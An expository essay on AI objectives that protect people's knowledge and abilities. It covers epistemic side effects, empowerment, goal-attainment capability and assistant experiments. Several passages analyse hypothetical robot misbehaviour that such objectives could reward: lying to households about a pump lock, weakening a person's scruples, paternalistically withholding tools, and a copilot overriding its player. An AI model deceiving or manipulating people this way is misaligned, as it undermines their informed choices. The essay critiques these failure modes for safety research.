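Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith named this kind of harm an "epistemic side effect" in a 2022 workshop paper, *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, and discussed it further in *Epistemic Side Effects* (2023). An epistemic effect is a change that a sequence of actions makes to agents' knowledge or beliefs. It is a side effect if the objective doesn't explicitly specify it. Knowledge has to be true, so people can lose knowledge while their beliefs stay the same. For example, if you eat the cake in the fridge while your housemate is out, the housemate still expects to have cake after dinner but is now wrong.

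They described several ways in which an AI might cause harm through others' beliefs. It can create false beliefs by giving wrong information, by doing something that others misinterpret, or by changing something without others seeing. It can cause ignorance, for example by changing a password. It can also do harm by creating true beliefs. In one example, Bob wrongly thinks that the mall is closed and that it would be safe if it were open. A virtual assistant correctly tells him it is open, so he goes and catches an infection.

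To discourage such effects, Klassen and colleagues adapted the method that they had used for physical side effects. The robot acts first and sees everything. The person acts afterwards and sees only part of the state. When the robot finishes in state $x$, it receives an extra reward proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}_V\big[V(o,x)\big]$$

where $V(o,x)$ is the return that a person with history $o$ can expect from state $x$. The average covers the different tasks and policies the person might have. The formula needs both arguments because the person's history determines how they act, while the true state determines what happens as a result. A designer who doesn't want to reward the robot for improving the person's situation can cap the extra reward at its value for the starting state.

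The researchers tried this in a small simulated kitchen. The robot cooks a meal using utensils from a corner cupboard and dishes from a cupboard on the right, and can leave them in either cupboard afterwards. The person cannot see the robot working or look inside closed cupboards. The table compares three robots: one with no extra reward, one that assumes the person sees everything, and one that accounts for what the person sees. The figures show the person's additional reward or loss.

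| What the person does | No extra reward | Assumes the person sees everything | Models what the person sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| looks for dishes, in both cupboards if necessary | −7 | 0 | 0 |
| looks for utensils, in both cupboards if necessary | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| looks for dishes, in one cupboard only | cannot finish | 0 | 0 |
| crosses a wet floor marked by a sign | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| goes to the fridge, past expired food in a cupboard | −8 | −8 | 0 |

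The robot with no extra reward left everything in the corner cupboard, which was quickest for it. The robot that assumed full sight left everything in the right-hand cupboard, because a person who knew where things were could get them from there in fewer steps. Only the robot that modelled the person's sight put each item back where the person expected it, and it lost 4 points by doing so. It also walked around the "Wet Floor" sign instead of knocking it over, and closed the cupboard with the expired food in it.

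The robot's model was wrong about the person who checked only one cupboard, because it expected them to check both. Putting things back was still the right choice, since it protects people who search badly as well as those who search well. The robot had no action for speaking or leaving a note. If it could have left a note that the person was sure to read, and lost only 1 point by doing so, leaving the note would have scored better under the same objective than tidying, which lost 4 points.

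These experiments show that the objective can represent harms of this kind, but they are weak evidence that a robot could avoid them in a real home, because the researchers wrote the person's possible policies by hand and gave the robot the correct expected returns. The workshop paper suggests that a robot could estimate the returns by simulating the person. It would sample goals the person might have, learn a policy for each, and calculate how well that policy does. This requires the robot to know what the person would observe in every state and to have actions equivalent to the person's. A tall robot would simulate someone who can reach the high shelf, so it could learn to leave a note about the cup but not to leave the cup lower down.

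In both the mall and the kitchen, the true belief did harm only because the person also had a false one. Bob thought the mall was safe, and the person in the kitchen didn't realize that the food had expired. If someone's probabilities are accurate and they choose the best policy, free and accurate information can't lower their knowledge-limited reachability on average, because they could ignore it. Telling the person that the food had expired would therefore have protected them just as effectively as closing the cupboard did, while also informing them. The two actions score equally under the kitchen robot's objective. Klassen and colleagues acknowledged that this might lead to censorship, giving the example of a news app that hides bad news to avoid upsetting its reader.

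### Control that a person can perceive

Empowerment is an information-theoretic measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what it later perceives, so its definition of control includes perception. If every action has one certain result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can bring about (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013, *Empowerment*). States that the agent's sensors cannot tell apart count as one.

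Suppose a person has eight labelled buttons that set the heating to eight different temperatures, and a thermometer shows the result. Their empowerment is $\log_2 8=3$ bits. If the robot takes the thermometer away, the person can feel only whether the room is cold, comfortable or hot. The buttons still produce the same eight temperatures, but the person's empowerment falls to $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits.

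Knowledge-limited reachability doesn't change in this case. The person knows which button gives 19 degrees, and pressing it still works. But they can no longer check whether it worked, which will matter when a button fails. Perceived control may also matter for its own sake. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) cites studies in which people associated low empowerment in a control task with frustration, and performed better when their empowerment was high.

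What a person knows before acting also affects their empowerment. Suppose one button turns a lamp on and another turns it off, and the robot has rewired them, with an even chance that they are now swapped. Someone who knows the wiring has 1 bit of empowerment. For someone who doesn't, each button leaves the lamp on half the time, so the choice of button carries no information about the result and their empowerment is 0. If a label shows the wiring and is right three times out of four, someone relying on it has about 0.19 bits. This agrees with a general result from Salge and colleagues that an agent's average empowerment is highest when it knows the state, lowest when it knows nothing about it, and in between when it has partial information.

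The chance of turning the lamp on with a single press is 1, 1/2 and 3/4 in these three cases. A person with no empowerment still succeeds half the time by luck, since empowerment measures only the person's influence on the outcome.

Including perception in the measure is dangerous when nobody can perceive the harm. Suppose a switch on the kitchen tap sends the water through a filter that removes lead, and filtered and unfiltered water look and taste the same. The robot takes out the filter cartridge to use it elsewhere. Full-information reachability for a glass of filtered water falls from 1 to 0. But the switch makes no perceptible difference with or without the cartridge, so the empowerment it gives the person is $\log_2 1=0$ in both cases. If the person could test for lead, their empowerment would have fallen from 1 bit to 0.

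The person's health would eventually suffer, and Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to death, so the measure would register the harm if it covered a long enough period. That period could be years, and the number of possible action sequences grows very quickly with the number of steps. In the maze that researchers first used to illustrate empowerment, an agent with five actions has $5^{10}$ possible sequences over ten steps, or almost ten million. A penalty that covers only a short period would give the robot a reason to take the cartridge instead of a lamp that the person would miss.

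### False beliefs and what the measure rewards

Knowledge-limited reachability, as defined above, would miss the cartridge too. The probabilities $b$ belong to the person, who is sure that the filter works, so $R_K$ stays at 1. The remedy is to let the person choose a policy according to their beliefs and then calculate what that policy achieves in the actual state:

$$R_K^{\text{true}}(o,x;G)=V_G^{\hat\pi}(o,x),\qquad \hat\pi=\arg\max_\pi\sum_{x'}b(x'|o)\,V_G^\pi(o,x')$$

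The extra reward in the kitchen experiments also combines the person's own policy with the true state. In the document example, the correction changes which behaviour the penalty favours. Suppose the robot moves the document to the cabinet while the owner still thinks it is in her desk. She opens the desk drawer first. Her chance of finding the document is then zero if she gives up, or 1/4 if she thinks of the cabinet, because she has time to open two of its eight drawers.

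| What the robot tells her | Loss according to her beliefs | Loss according to the true state |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 3/4 or 1 |
| that it is in the cabinet | 5/8 | 5/8 |
| which drawer it is in | 0 | 0 |

The losses in the right-hand column are averages over the drawers the robot might have used. A penalty based on her beliefs would be lower if the robot said nothing than if it told her that the document is somewhere in the cabinet. With the corrected version, saying nothing is the worst option.

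The corrected measure generally favours informing people, as Heitzig and Potham hoped their measure of human power would. Their 2025 paper made the measure depend on people's information and reasoning so that a robot would have a reason to share what it knows. In 2026 they expected a robot with their objective to provide useful information and teach people skills. But information is useful only to those who can understand it. In their example, a robot does research and tells a person its findings, but only the robot can understand some of them, so it might gain more power than the person it is trying to help.

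A more serious problem is that false beliefs sometimes help people get what they want. Heitzig and Potham listed "potential strategic manipulation of human beliefs" among the possible results of their objective. They thought a robot might mislead people about each other's behaviour if correct beliefs would make it harder for people to attain their goals. This could happen in dilemmas where the result is bad for everyone if each person acts on correct expectations.

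Suppose several households share a well. Each would take extra water if it expected no reaction from the others, and the well would then run dry by August. The robot falsely tells each household that the others will lock the pump if anyone takes too much, so they all hold back and have water in August. An objective that counts only whether the households have water in August ranks the lie above the truth. Calculating the results from the true state doesn't change this ranking, because the households hold back only if they believe the lie.

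Heitzig and Potham hypothesized that a robot would behave like this, but didn't prove it. They were also unsure whether the behavior would be undesirable, since the robot would do it only when it increased human power as their objective measures it. That view is generous in the case of the well, because the households might have agreed on a real, enforced rule about the pump, but have no reason to do so while they think one exists. They also depend on the robot's story, and the arrangement could collapse the first time somebody takes too much and nothing happens.

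Klassen and colleagues suggested penalizing the robot for differences between what people believe about each other's behaviour and the robot's own model of that behaviour. This would discourage the lie about the pump and encourage the robot to share its predictions. It wouldn't cover false beliefs about a document or a water filter, so the designer would need to add a similar penalty for those. They also considered penalizing false beliefs directly, but noted that people accept some of them, such as children's belief in the tooth fairy. Either way, the robot would have to estimate people's beliefs, which it can't observe directly.

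## What the person could do at best and what they would actually do

Someone can know which button opens the garage and still press the wrong one. Reachability and its knowledge-limited version don't account for such mistakes, because both take a maximum over the person's policies. People often do worse than that maximum because they get tired, misread labels and follow habits. A measure can include these mistakes by replacing the maximum with a goal-conditioned policy, which models how the person would act if they had a given goal.

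### Goal-attainment capability

Heitzig and Potham built their 2026 measure of human power on such a policy. For a person with goal $G$ in state $x$, the goal-attainment capability is

$$C(x;G)=I[x\in G]+I[x\notin G\cup T]\;\gamma_H\sum_h\pi_G(h|x)\sum_a\pi_A(a|x)\sum_z P(z|x,a,h)\,C(z;G)$$

The first term is 1 if the goal already holds. $T$ is the set of terminal states, where the modelled world ends. If the goal doesn't hold in a terminal state, the capability is 0. In every other state, the capability is calculated from the possible next states. $\pi_G(h|x)$ is the probability that a person with goal $G$ takes action $h$ in state $x$. As before, $\pi_A$ is the AI's actual policy, $P$ gives the probability of each next state $z$, and $\gamma_H$ is the person's discount factor. If other people are present, the formula also averages over their actions and all the goals they might have.

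The formula for $R_H(x;G)$ under the AI's actual policy is the same as this one, except that it uses the person's best action where $C$ averages over their actions. An average cannot exceed a maximum, so $C\le R_H$. The two are equal if the modelled person always takes the best action.

Heitzig and Potham derived part of the formula from conditions that they thought any such measure should meet. For example, the capability must be 0 exactly when the person has no chance of attaining the goal, and outside the goal it must depend only on how likely each level of capability is at the next step. These conditions don't determine how to average over uncertain outcomes, so Heitzig and Potham chose the plain average because it is the simplest. If the next step leads to the goal or to permanent failure with equal probability, the plain average gives $0.5\gamma_H$. Squaring the capabilities, averaging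 them and then taking the square root would also meet the conditions, but would give about $0.71\gamma_H$.

### Habit and noisy choice

The capability is only as good as the model of behaviour behind it. In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham used a mixture of habit and imperfect reasoning:

$$\pi_G(h|x)=\nu\,\pi^0(h|x)+(1-\nu)\,\frac{e^{\lambda Q(x,h)}}{\sum_{h'}e^{\lambda Q(x,h')}}$$

The 2026 paper gives a mixture of two policies as an example of how the person might act. With probability $\nu$, the person acts out of habit and follows the default policy $\pi^0$, which also reflects social norms. Otherwise, they choose by a softmax rule that makes actions with a higher value $Q$ more likely, to a degree set by the rationality parameter $\lambda$. At $\lambda=0$ the choice is random, and as $\lambda$ grows, the person chooses the best action more reliably.

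In a simple case, a panel has $n$ buttons, one of which reaches the goal. The right button has a value of 1 and the others 0, $\lambda$ is 3, and there is no habit or discounting. The person then presses the right button with probability $e^3/(e^3+n-1)$.

| Buttons on the panel | Reachability with the best policy | Modelled chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.51 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.09 |

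If a robot adds 198 useless buttons to a panel of two, a penalty on the person's best-case losses is 0, because the right button still works. A penalty on losses of capability is 0.86.

Habit can affect a person's success as much as clutter does. Suppose that on the panel of 20, the person reaches half the time for the place where the right button has always been. They succeed about 76% of the time, but only 26% of the time if the robot swaps that button with another. Klassen and colleagues would call this a policy side effect, since the person's old plan fails although a new one would work.

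The softmax rule's obvious fault is that it gives every wrong button the same weight, however easy it is to rule out. With $\lambda=3$, it predicts that a passenger in a lift with 40 floor buttons will press the right one only 34% of the time. Lift buttons are numbered in order, so a realistic model needs a higher $\lambda$ for them. With 200 buttons, a person needs a $\lambda$ of about 8.3 to do as well as with two buttons at $\lambda=3$. Both of Heitzig and Potham's papers let the parameter depend on the state, so a robot could offset the harm of a long list by arranging it well.

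### Menus and confirmations

Extra buttons are less clearly harmful if each serves a different goal. Heitzig and Potham's power score adds up the squared capabilities for all goals. With $\lambda=3$, two buttons score 1.8, 19 buttons score 5.3 and 200 buttons score 1.7. The score is highest with about $e^\lambda-1$ buttons, which is 19 here. A robot that maximized the person's empowerment would offer as many buttons as it could, because empowerment doesn't account for mistakes.

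The difference between best-case and actual behaviour also determines whether a robot should ask for confirmation. Suppose a person wants the robot to do either A or B. The robot acts once the person has given the same order $k$ times in a row, and starts a new round if the answers in a round disagree. Each answer takes one step, and the discount factor is 0.99 per step.

| Times the person must give the order | Capability, person who never errs | Capability, person who errs one time in ten |
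|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.891 |
| 2 | 0.980 | 0.964 |
| 3 | 0.970 | 0.958 |

A request for confirmation only delays someone who never makes mistakes, so a measure based on the best policy counts it as a small harm. Heitzig and Potham found that asking once is best when the person errs one time in ten. In their 2025 version, the robot asks twice because the calculation leaves out the delay in the round that succeeds.

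### Collman's critique of non-obstruction

Turner's non-obstruction condition requires that switching on an AI not leave people worse off for any listed goal, so whether an AI meets it depends on how well people pursue each goal. Joe Collman pointed out to Turner that if the calculation assumes people pursue every goal well, the AI can meet the condition with a plan that gives good results to people who act almost perfectly and terrible results to everyone else.

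Suppose a robot fits a medicine cabinet with the 200-button panel. The right button opens the cabinet, and each of the others locks it for good. Someone who never errs can still get the medicine, so the robot counts as non-obstructive when judged by what the person could do at best. But a person with $\lambda=3$ locks the cabinet in 91% of attempts.

The obvious fix is to use people's real, fallible policies on both sides of the comparison, as Turner's definition allows, but Collman argued that this causes a different problem. Without the AI, people might aim badly and end up serving one narrow goal extremely well. A non-obstructive AI then has to do at least as well on that goal, even if doing slightly worse on it would greatly help with the others.

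In one of his examples, people can't yet tell whether they want P or Q. Their present plan is good for Q but does only 40% as well for P. The AI knows a plan that is 99% as good for Q and much better for P. Telling them about it would leave them slightly worse off if they want Q, so strict non-obstruction forbids this. Collman and Turner agreed that a small margin would deal with the likely cases. For example, the AI may tell them about the plan if they need only achieve 98% of what they would have achieved without the AI.

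Turner mainly replied that he meant non-obstruction to explain why people want corrigible AI, which they can correct or switch off, and had never meant it as a rule for an AI to optimize under. He argued that if people pursue a goal badly, a corrigible AI will not get them a good outcome either, and that in the real world people pursue the relevant goals reasonably well. Collman was not persuaded that they do. He expected people to become very powerful at pursuing goals but sometimes choose the wrong one.

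The reply works for a concept that people use to think about AI, but it doesn't help a designer who wants to put the person's losses into a penalty. The penalty needs an actual model of the person, and the AI will look for plans that do well under that model. The table shows how the penalty for expanding the panel from two buttons to 200 depends on the value of $\lambda$ the designer assumes.

| Assumed $\lambda$ | Success with 2 buttons | Success with 200 buttons | Penalty |
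|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random choice) | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.01 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| no mistakes | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the true value is 3, a large error in either direction makes the penalty too small, because a designer who overrates the person expects them to cope with the clutter, while one who underrates the person thinks there was little to lose. Collman's objection therefore applies to any model that is wrong about people's competence, including the extreme case of assuming perfect competence. Heitzig and Potham warned of "wishful thinking" because a convenient but inaccurate model of human behaviour could make a robot's plans look better than they are.

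### Would not and could not

A model of behaviour can treat something a person would not do as something they could not do. Conditioning on the goal removes the simplest version of this problem. A person who dislikes coffee still has a high capability for making it, because the model predicts what they would do if they wanted some. But the model still includes habits and norms, which can keep people from using options they have.

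Suppose three neighbours would each need to stand on a chair to reach a high shelf. One has a bad knee and can't climb. Another thinks standing on furniture is rude, so she does it only one time in twenty when she wants something from the shelf. The third is too afraid of heights to do it. A robot now locks all the chairs in a shed. If capability is measured by what the polite neighbour would actually do, she loses only 0.05, so the robot's penalty is almost nothing. Her loss is 1 if the measure assumes she follows her best policy.

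One philosophical account of ability, the conditional analysis, falls between these two measures. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) sets it out, a person has the ability to do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. In the behaviour model, this roughly means removing habits that stop the person from trying, while keeping the mistakes they make when they do try.

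| Situation before the robot acts | Best policy | Success if they tried | What they would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 buttons, one of which works | 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| neighbour with a bad knee | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| neighbour who thinks it rude to stand on a chair | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| neighbour who is too afraid to stand on a chair | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The "success if they tried" figure is the most sensible one in the first three rows. It reflects the clutter on the panel and treats the polite neighbour as able to reach the shelf. The frightened neighbour illustrates the standard objection to the conditional analysis. She would succeed if she tried, so the analysis implies that she is able to reach the shelf, but she is unable to try. Some philosophers have reformulated ability as a disposition to succeed when trying. *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster, 2017) showed that this version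 shares some of the problems of the conditional analysis.

The objection matters for AI because a system could prevent people from trying. If a robot sedates someone who has a phone beside her, she would still succeed in calling for help if she tried. A penalty for making such attempts fail would therefore be 0. The designer can fix this case by counting her as able to phone only when she is awake. A suitable condition is harder to find for fear, addiction or a false belief that trying is pointless.

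One way to tell the polite neighbour from the frightened one is to make the goal more important. If the shelf held an inhaler and someone was having an asthma attack, the polite neighbour would climb on the chair at once, while the frightened one might still be unable to. In Heitzig and Potham's theory, a goal is just a set of states and doesn't include how much the person cares about it. But the theory's behaviour model lets habit and rationality vary with the goal, so the designer could give politeness less influence when the goal is to get the inhaler than when it is to get a cup.

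Success can also come from luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a distinction between simple and intentional ability. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die had the simple ability to do so, but intentional ability requires some control over the result. The capability for a single goal does not distinguish these two abilities, but Heitzig and Potham's power score does so across several goals. They express the score in bits by taking its base-2 logarithm. A person who can choose between heads and tails has a power of 1 bit. If the coin always lands heads, the power is 0, and if it lands at random, the power is $-1$ bit, even though each result has a chance of one half.

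### Rewards for changing the person

If a robot's reward depends on how people act, the robot can increase its reward by changing them. Under Heitzig and Potham's measure, it can gain by changing a person's habits. If it persuades the polite neighbour that manners don't matter, her capability for reaching the shelf rises from 0.05 to 1. It gains nothing by changing her goal, because the measure covers every goal she might have, whether or not she has it now.

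Better access to a shelf may be harmless, but the same incentive applies when a woman could read her husband's letters but never would. Her capability for finding out what is in them is close to 0, and a robot could raise it by weakening her scruples. Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to follow norms that generally help people attain their goals, such as driving on the agreed side of the road. That expectation does little to protect a norm that exists only to stop people from doing something. A penalty that counts only losses would neither reward the robot for weakening her scruples nor discourage it from doing so.

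The measure also gives less protection to people who are less competent. Removing the working button from a panel of two lowers the person's score by 0.95. Removing it from a panel of 200 lowers the score by only 0.09, because the model predicts that they would rarely have found it. The robot might likewise incur little penalty for removing an option from a person with dementia. Heitzig and Potham partly compensate for this in how they combine different people's scores. With the setting they chose, no gain to someone who already has at least 1 bit of power can make up for reducing another person's power from 1 bit to 0.

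A low estimate of a person's competence can also lead a robot to withhold things from them. In that analysis, the robot gives people the means to harm themselves only if it predicts that they most probably won't. This seems reasonable for a chainsaw, but it makes an adult's access to tools depend on the robot's estimate of their competence. A measure based on the best policy avoids this paternalism because it assumes that everyone will use a chainsaw safely. The same assumption makes it count a chainsaw as a gain for a four-year-old.

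### Skill as part of the state

Skills change with use, so a model that treats a person's competence as fixed will miss some of the effects an AI has on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes general from specific ability with the example of a trained tennis player. She has the specific ability to serve when she is on the court with a racquet and ball. She lacks it when she is miles from any court without a racquet, but she keeps the general ability because she has been trained. A robot could remove her specific ability by taking her racquet, and her general ability by playing all her matches for her until she has forgotten how to serve.

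Reachability from the present state is closer to specific ability than to general ability. If a tennis player lost her ability to serve while her racquet was in a cupboard she couldn't open, the measure would not change, because she already couldn't serve. One philosophical proposal is that having a general ability means having the specific ability in a certain range of circumstances. A designer could apply this by averaging the person's capability over many states, including some where the person has the right equipment and the AI is switched off.

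The behaviour model can represent skill by letting the rationality parameter $\lambda$ depend on the state. A lesson is then an action that leads to states with a higher $\lambda$, and a year without practice leads to states with a lower one. On the panel of 20 buttons, a person with $\lambda=3$ succeeds 51% of the time. This rises to 96% if lessons raise $\lambda$ to 6, and falls to 28% if lack of practice lowers it to 2. Reachability with the best policy is 1 in all three cases. The robot cannot restore a lost skill by telling the person where to look, as it can with a misplaced document, since many philosophers hold that people need practice to develop and maintain a skill.

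Heitzig and Potham noted that a state-dependent parameter gives the robot a reason to prefer states in which people choose better. This incentive can disappear if the measure counts the robot's own help. If the robot presses the right button whenever the person asks, the person's capability is 1 regardless of lessons or lost practice. In the appendix to their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a chance at each step that the robot breaks down and does nothing. If the robot has a 10% chance of being out of service when the person needs the button, the person's capability is 0.95 at the original skill level, nearly 1 after lessons and 0.93 after a year without practice. The lack of practice then lowers capability by 0.02, compared with 0.23 if the designer assumes that the robot will be idle.

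Gradual loss is also easy to miss if the comparison allows a tolerance. If each task that the robot takes over reduces the person's chance of success by 0.1%, no single task exceeds a tolerance of 2%, but several hundred together do. Turner discussed a similar problem with a series of AI systems that each try to make people click on things. Each system leaves people only slightly less able to pursue their own goals, so most of the decline is hidden if each is compared with the situation just before it. He suggested comparing them all with a fixed earlier point, such as the early twenty-first century.

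### Evidence of skill loss

Colonoscopy provides some direct evidence that people's unaided performance can fall after they start working with AI. Doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Detection software marks suspicious areas on the screen. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

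*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The study compared examinations the doctors performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced AI software and in the three months after. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before the change (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Exposure to AI was still associated with a lower detection rate after the researchers adjusted for other factors (odds ratio 0.69).

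If about the same share of patients had adenomas in both periods, the doctors missed roughly a fifth of the patients whose adenomas they would previously have found. Only a measure of what the doctors actually do without the software would show this loss. A measure based on the best policy would not show it, because the doctors had the same instruments and could move them in the same ways. A measure that counted the software's help might not show it either, since the doctors could do well as long as the software was running.

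However, the study was not randomized, so the patients examined without AI may have differed between the two periods, and the rate may have changed with the season or for some other reason. The review found no other study that directly tested whether clinicians lose skill after exposure to AI.

Beginners may respond differently. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors trained using detection software with doctors trained conventionally, and reported better quality measures in the first group's later colonoscopies. The study was retrospective and covered the independent work of only six doctors, so differences between individuals could easily account for the result. If both findings hold up, the same software can weaken the skills of experienced doctors and strengthen those of trainees. A model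 in which $\lambda$ always falls with the use of AI would then penalize a robot for helping people learn.

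## Estimating a person's abilities

A robot in a real house has to estimate how high a person can reach and which drawer they will open first, whereas the designer of a worked example can just decide these things. The robot needs to know which actions the person can take, what those actions lead to, what the person observes, and how they choose. All of this changes over time, because people learn, age, get injured and buy new tools.

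*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that can open any of four doors for a person. One door is too small for the person, and two others lead to the same place, so opening two well-chosen doors gives the person as many places to go as opening all four. A robot that didn't know the person's size would expect opening the small door to help.

Du and colleagues estimated the person's empowerment instead of reachability, and most later learning experiments also used empowerment. It is appealing because it requires neither a list of goals nor a guess about what the person wants.

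### Empowerment as channel capacity

The general definition of empowerment, which also covers actions with uncertain results, treats the world as a communication channel. The person puts in an action $A$, which may be a sequence of steps, and a later state $S'$ comes out. Empowerment in state $s$ is the capacity of this channel:

$$\mathfrak{E}(s)=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S'|s),\qquad I(A;S'|s)=H(S'|s)-H(S'|A,s)$$

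$H$ is entropy, the amount of uncertainty in bits. The first entropy measures how varied the results are. The second measures how much of that variety remains once the action is known, so the difference is the part the action controls.

Suppose a person can step north, south, east or west, and each step always leads to a different square. If they choose the four steps equally often, the uncertainty about the result is $\log_2 4=2$ bits, and knowing the step removes all of it, so their empowerment is 2 bits. If walls block east and west, those two steps leave the person in place. Choosing the four steps equally often then gives 1.5 bits, but making the three possible results equally likely gives the maximum, $\log_2 3\approx1.58$ bits. The probabilities $p(a)$ serve only to find this maximum and do not describe how the person actually walks.

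In a small world, a program can find the maximum exactly. With many possible states or long sequences of actions, this takes too much computing, so researchers have used approximations, each with its own assumptions about the person.

### The spread of final states

Du and colleagues added a weighted estimate of the person's empowerment to a robot's ordinary reward. In their first test, a simulated person on a grid tried to walk to a goal square, but heavy blocks shut them in. The robot could move the blocks but could not see the goal. A program estimated empowerment by simulating 1,000 random futures and taking the logarithm of the number of different final arrangements of the person and the blocks. It assumed that the person could step onto any free neighbouring square.

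The researchers compared this with robots that inferred the goal from the person's movements. The table gives the results of 100 trials in which the person started in the centre with a block on each side.

| Robot's method | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| infers the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% | 2.57 |
| infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
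| infers the goal, with every square as a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| increases empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference failed when the robot put a block on the true goal. The person then stood next to the block and waited, which gave the robot no further evidence, so neither moved again. The empowerment robot was slower, but it kept every direction open and did not need to guess the goal correctly.

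Counting final states doesn't work when positions vary continuously, because almost every simulated future ends somewhere slightly different. Du and colleagues used the variance of the final positions instead. They tried this in Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot could override the player's controls. It earned reward for landing at the right place but couldn't see where that was. One version also earned a small bonus for the variance of the lander's final position over ten random simulated flights.

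Twenty people practised for 25 games and then played 50 games with each copilot, without knowing how the copilots differed. They landed successfully in 17% of games with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the one that earned the bonus. Players found that the second copilot kept the lander steadier but gave them less control over the side thrusters. They rated their control at 4.7 out of 7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The study compared the two copilots only with each other, so it doesn't show that players did better than they would have alone.

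If the weight on the bonus was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. A hovering lander can reach far more positions than one on the ground, so an assistant rewarded only for preserving options would gain by preventing the landing that the player wants.

Variance is also a crude substitute for counting the positions a person can reach. Someone with full control who can reach only the two ends of a 20-metre corridor has a variance of 100 square metres and 1 bit of empowerment. If they could stop at any of 21 evenly spaced points from end to end, the variance would fall to about 37 square metres while empowerment would rise to 4.4 bits. The proxy therefore gives a higher score when the person has fewer options. It can also give a high score to someone with no control, such as a passenger in a drifting boat, because wind spreads the final positions too. Du and colleagues noted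 that the proxy assumes the same amount of noise in every state.

### Guessing a pedestrian's action from its result

Van der Heiden, Mirus and van Hoof (2020), in *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, estimated the empowerment of pedestrians around a moving robot. They used a variational estimate, which replaces a quantity that is too hard to calculate with a bound that a neural network can learn. It involves three networks:

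1. The first proposes a velocity $u$ for a pedestrian in situation $z$, with probability $\omega(u|z)$.
2. The second predicts the situation $z'$ that follows.
3. The third sees both situations and guesses which velocity connected them. It gives the true one probability $q(u|z',z)$.

The estimate is

$$\hat I=\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(u|z',z)-\log\omega(u|z)\big]$$

If the pedestrian has room to move, different velocities lead to visibly different situations, so the third network guesses well and the estimate is high. Its guesses get worse when the robot is in the way, because several velocities then lead to much the same result. For the person with four free steps, a perfect guesser gives the true step probability 1 instead of 1/4, which gives the same 2 bits as before. A poor guesser can only lower the figure. The estimate can therefore fall in some situations because the network guesses badly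 there, even if the pedestrian has lost no options.

In 500 simulated crossings, five pedestrians took 9.1 seconds on average to reach their destinations with the robot trained on this empowerment estimate, and 10.7 seconds with one using SARL, an earlier navigation method. They also took 9.1 seconds when the robot was invisible to them, so the empowerment robot did not measurably delay them. Its own trip took 10.9 seconds, compared with 10.6 for SARL. Thirty people who steered a pedestrian in the simulator gave the empowerment robot the highest ratings for social behaviour.

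The estimate covers only one step ahead, and the velocities come from the first network's hypothetical pedestrian rather than from any particular person. In the simulated crossings, every pedestrian also avoided collisions by the same rule. The method gives the robot no way to detect that one of the five uses a walking frame and cannot step aside.

### Learning from recorded actions

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) measured effective empowerment, which is the information between a person's action and a later state, computed from the person's actual behaviour rather than maximised over $p(a)$. The program doesn't need a list of the person's possible actions, but it has to observe every action they take.

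They estimated it by contrastive learning, in which a network learns to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. One network sees the present state and both agents' actions, and has to pick out the state that really followed from a batch of others. A second network has the same task but does not see the person's action. If knowing the action makes the true later state much easier to pick out, the action mattered. In the ideal case, the difference between the two networks' scores is, up to a constant,

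$$\log\frac{P(s^+|s,a)}{P(s^+|s)}$$

where $s^+$ is a state some random number of steps later and $a$ is the person's action. The assistant receives this difference as its reward. Suppose a person uses four doors equally often, and each leads to a different room. Without seeing the person's choice, the second network can give the right room a probability of only 1/4, while the first can be certain, so the reward is again 2 bits.

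On Du and colleagues' grid with two blocks, the older method learned faster, but both methods eventually did about equally well. With five, seven and ten blocks, the contrastive method earned much higher rewards, and the older method did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Myers and colleagues then used the cooking game Overcooked, where the assistant sees only images and the simulated cook is a program trained to imitate play. The table shows average rewards in three kitchens.

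| Kitchen | Contrastive method | Infers the cook's reward | Spread of final states | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In the cramped room, a robot that tried to help by increasing the spread of final states was far more of a hindrance than one that moved at random.

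No real people took part in these experiments. The assistant also learns by trial and error alongside the person, so a real user would have to deal with its mistakes while it learned.

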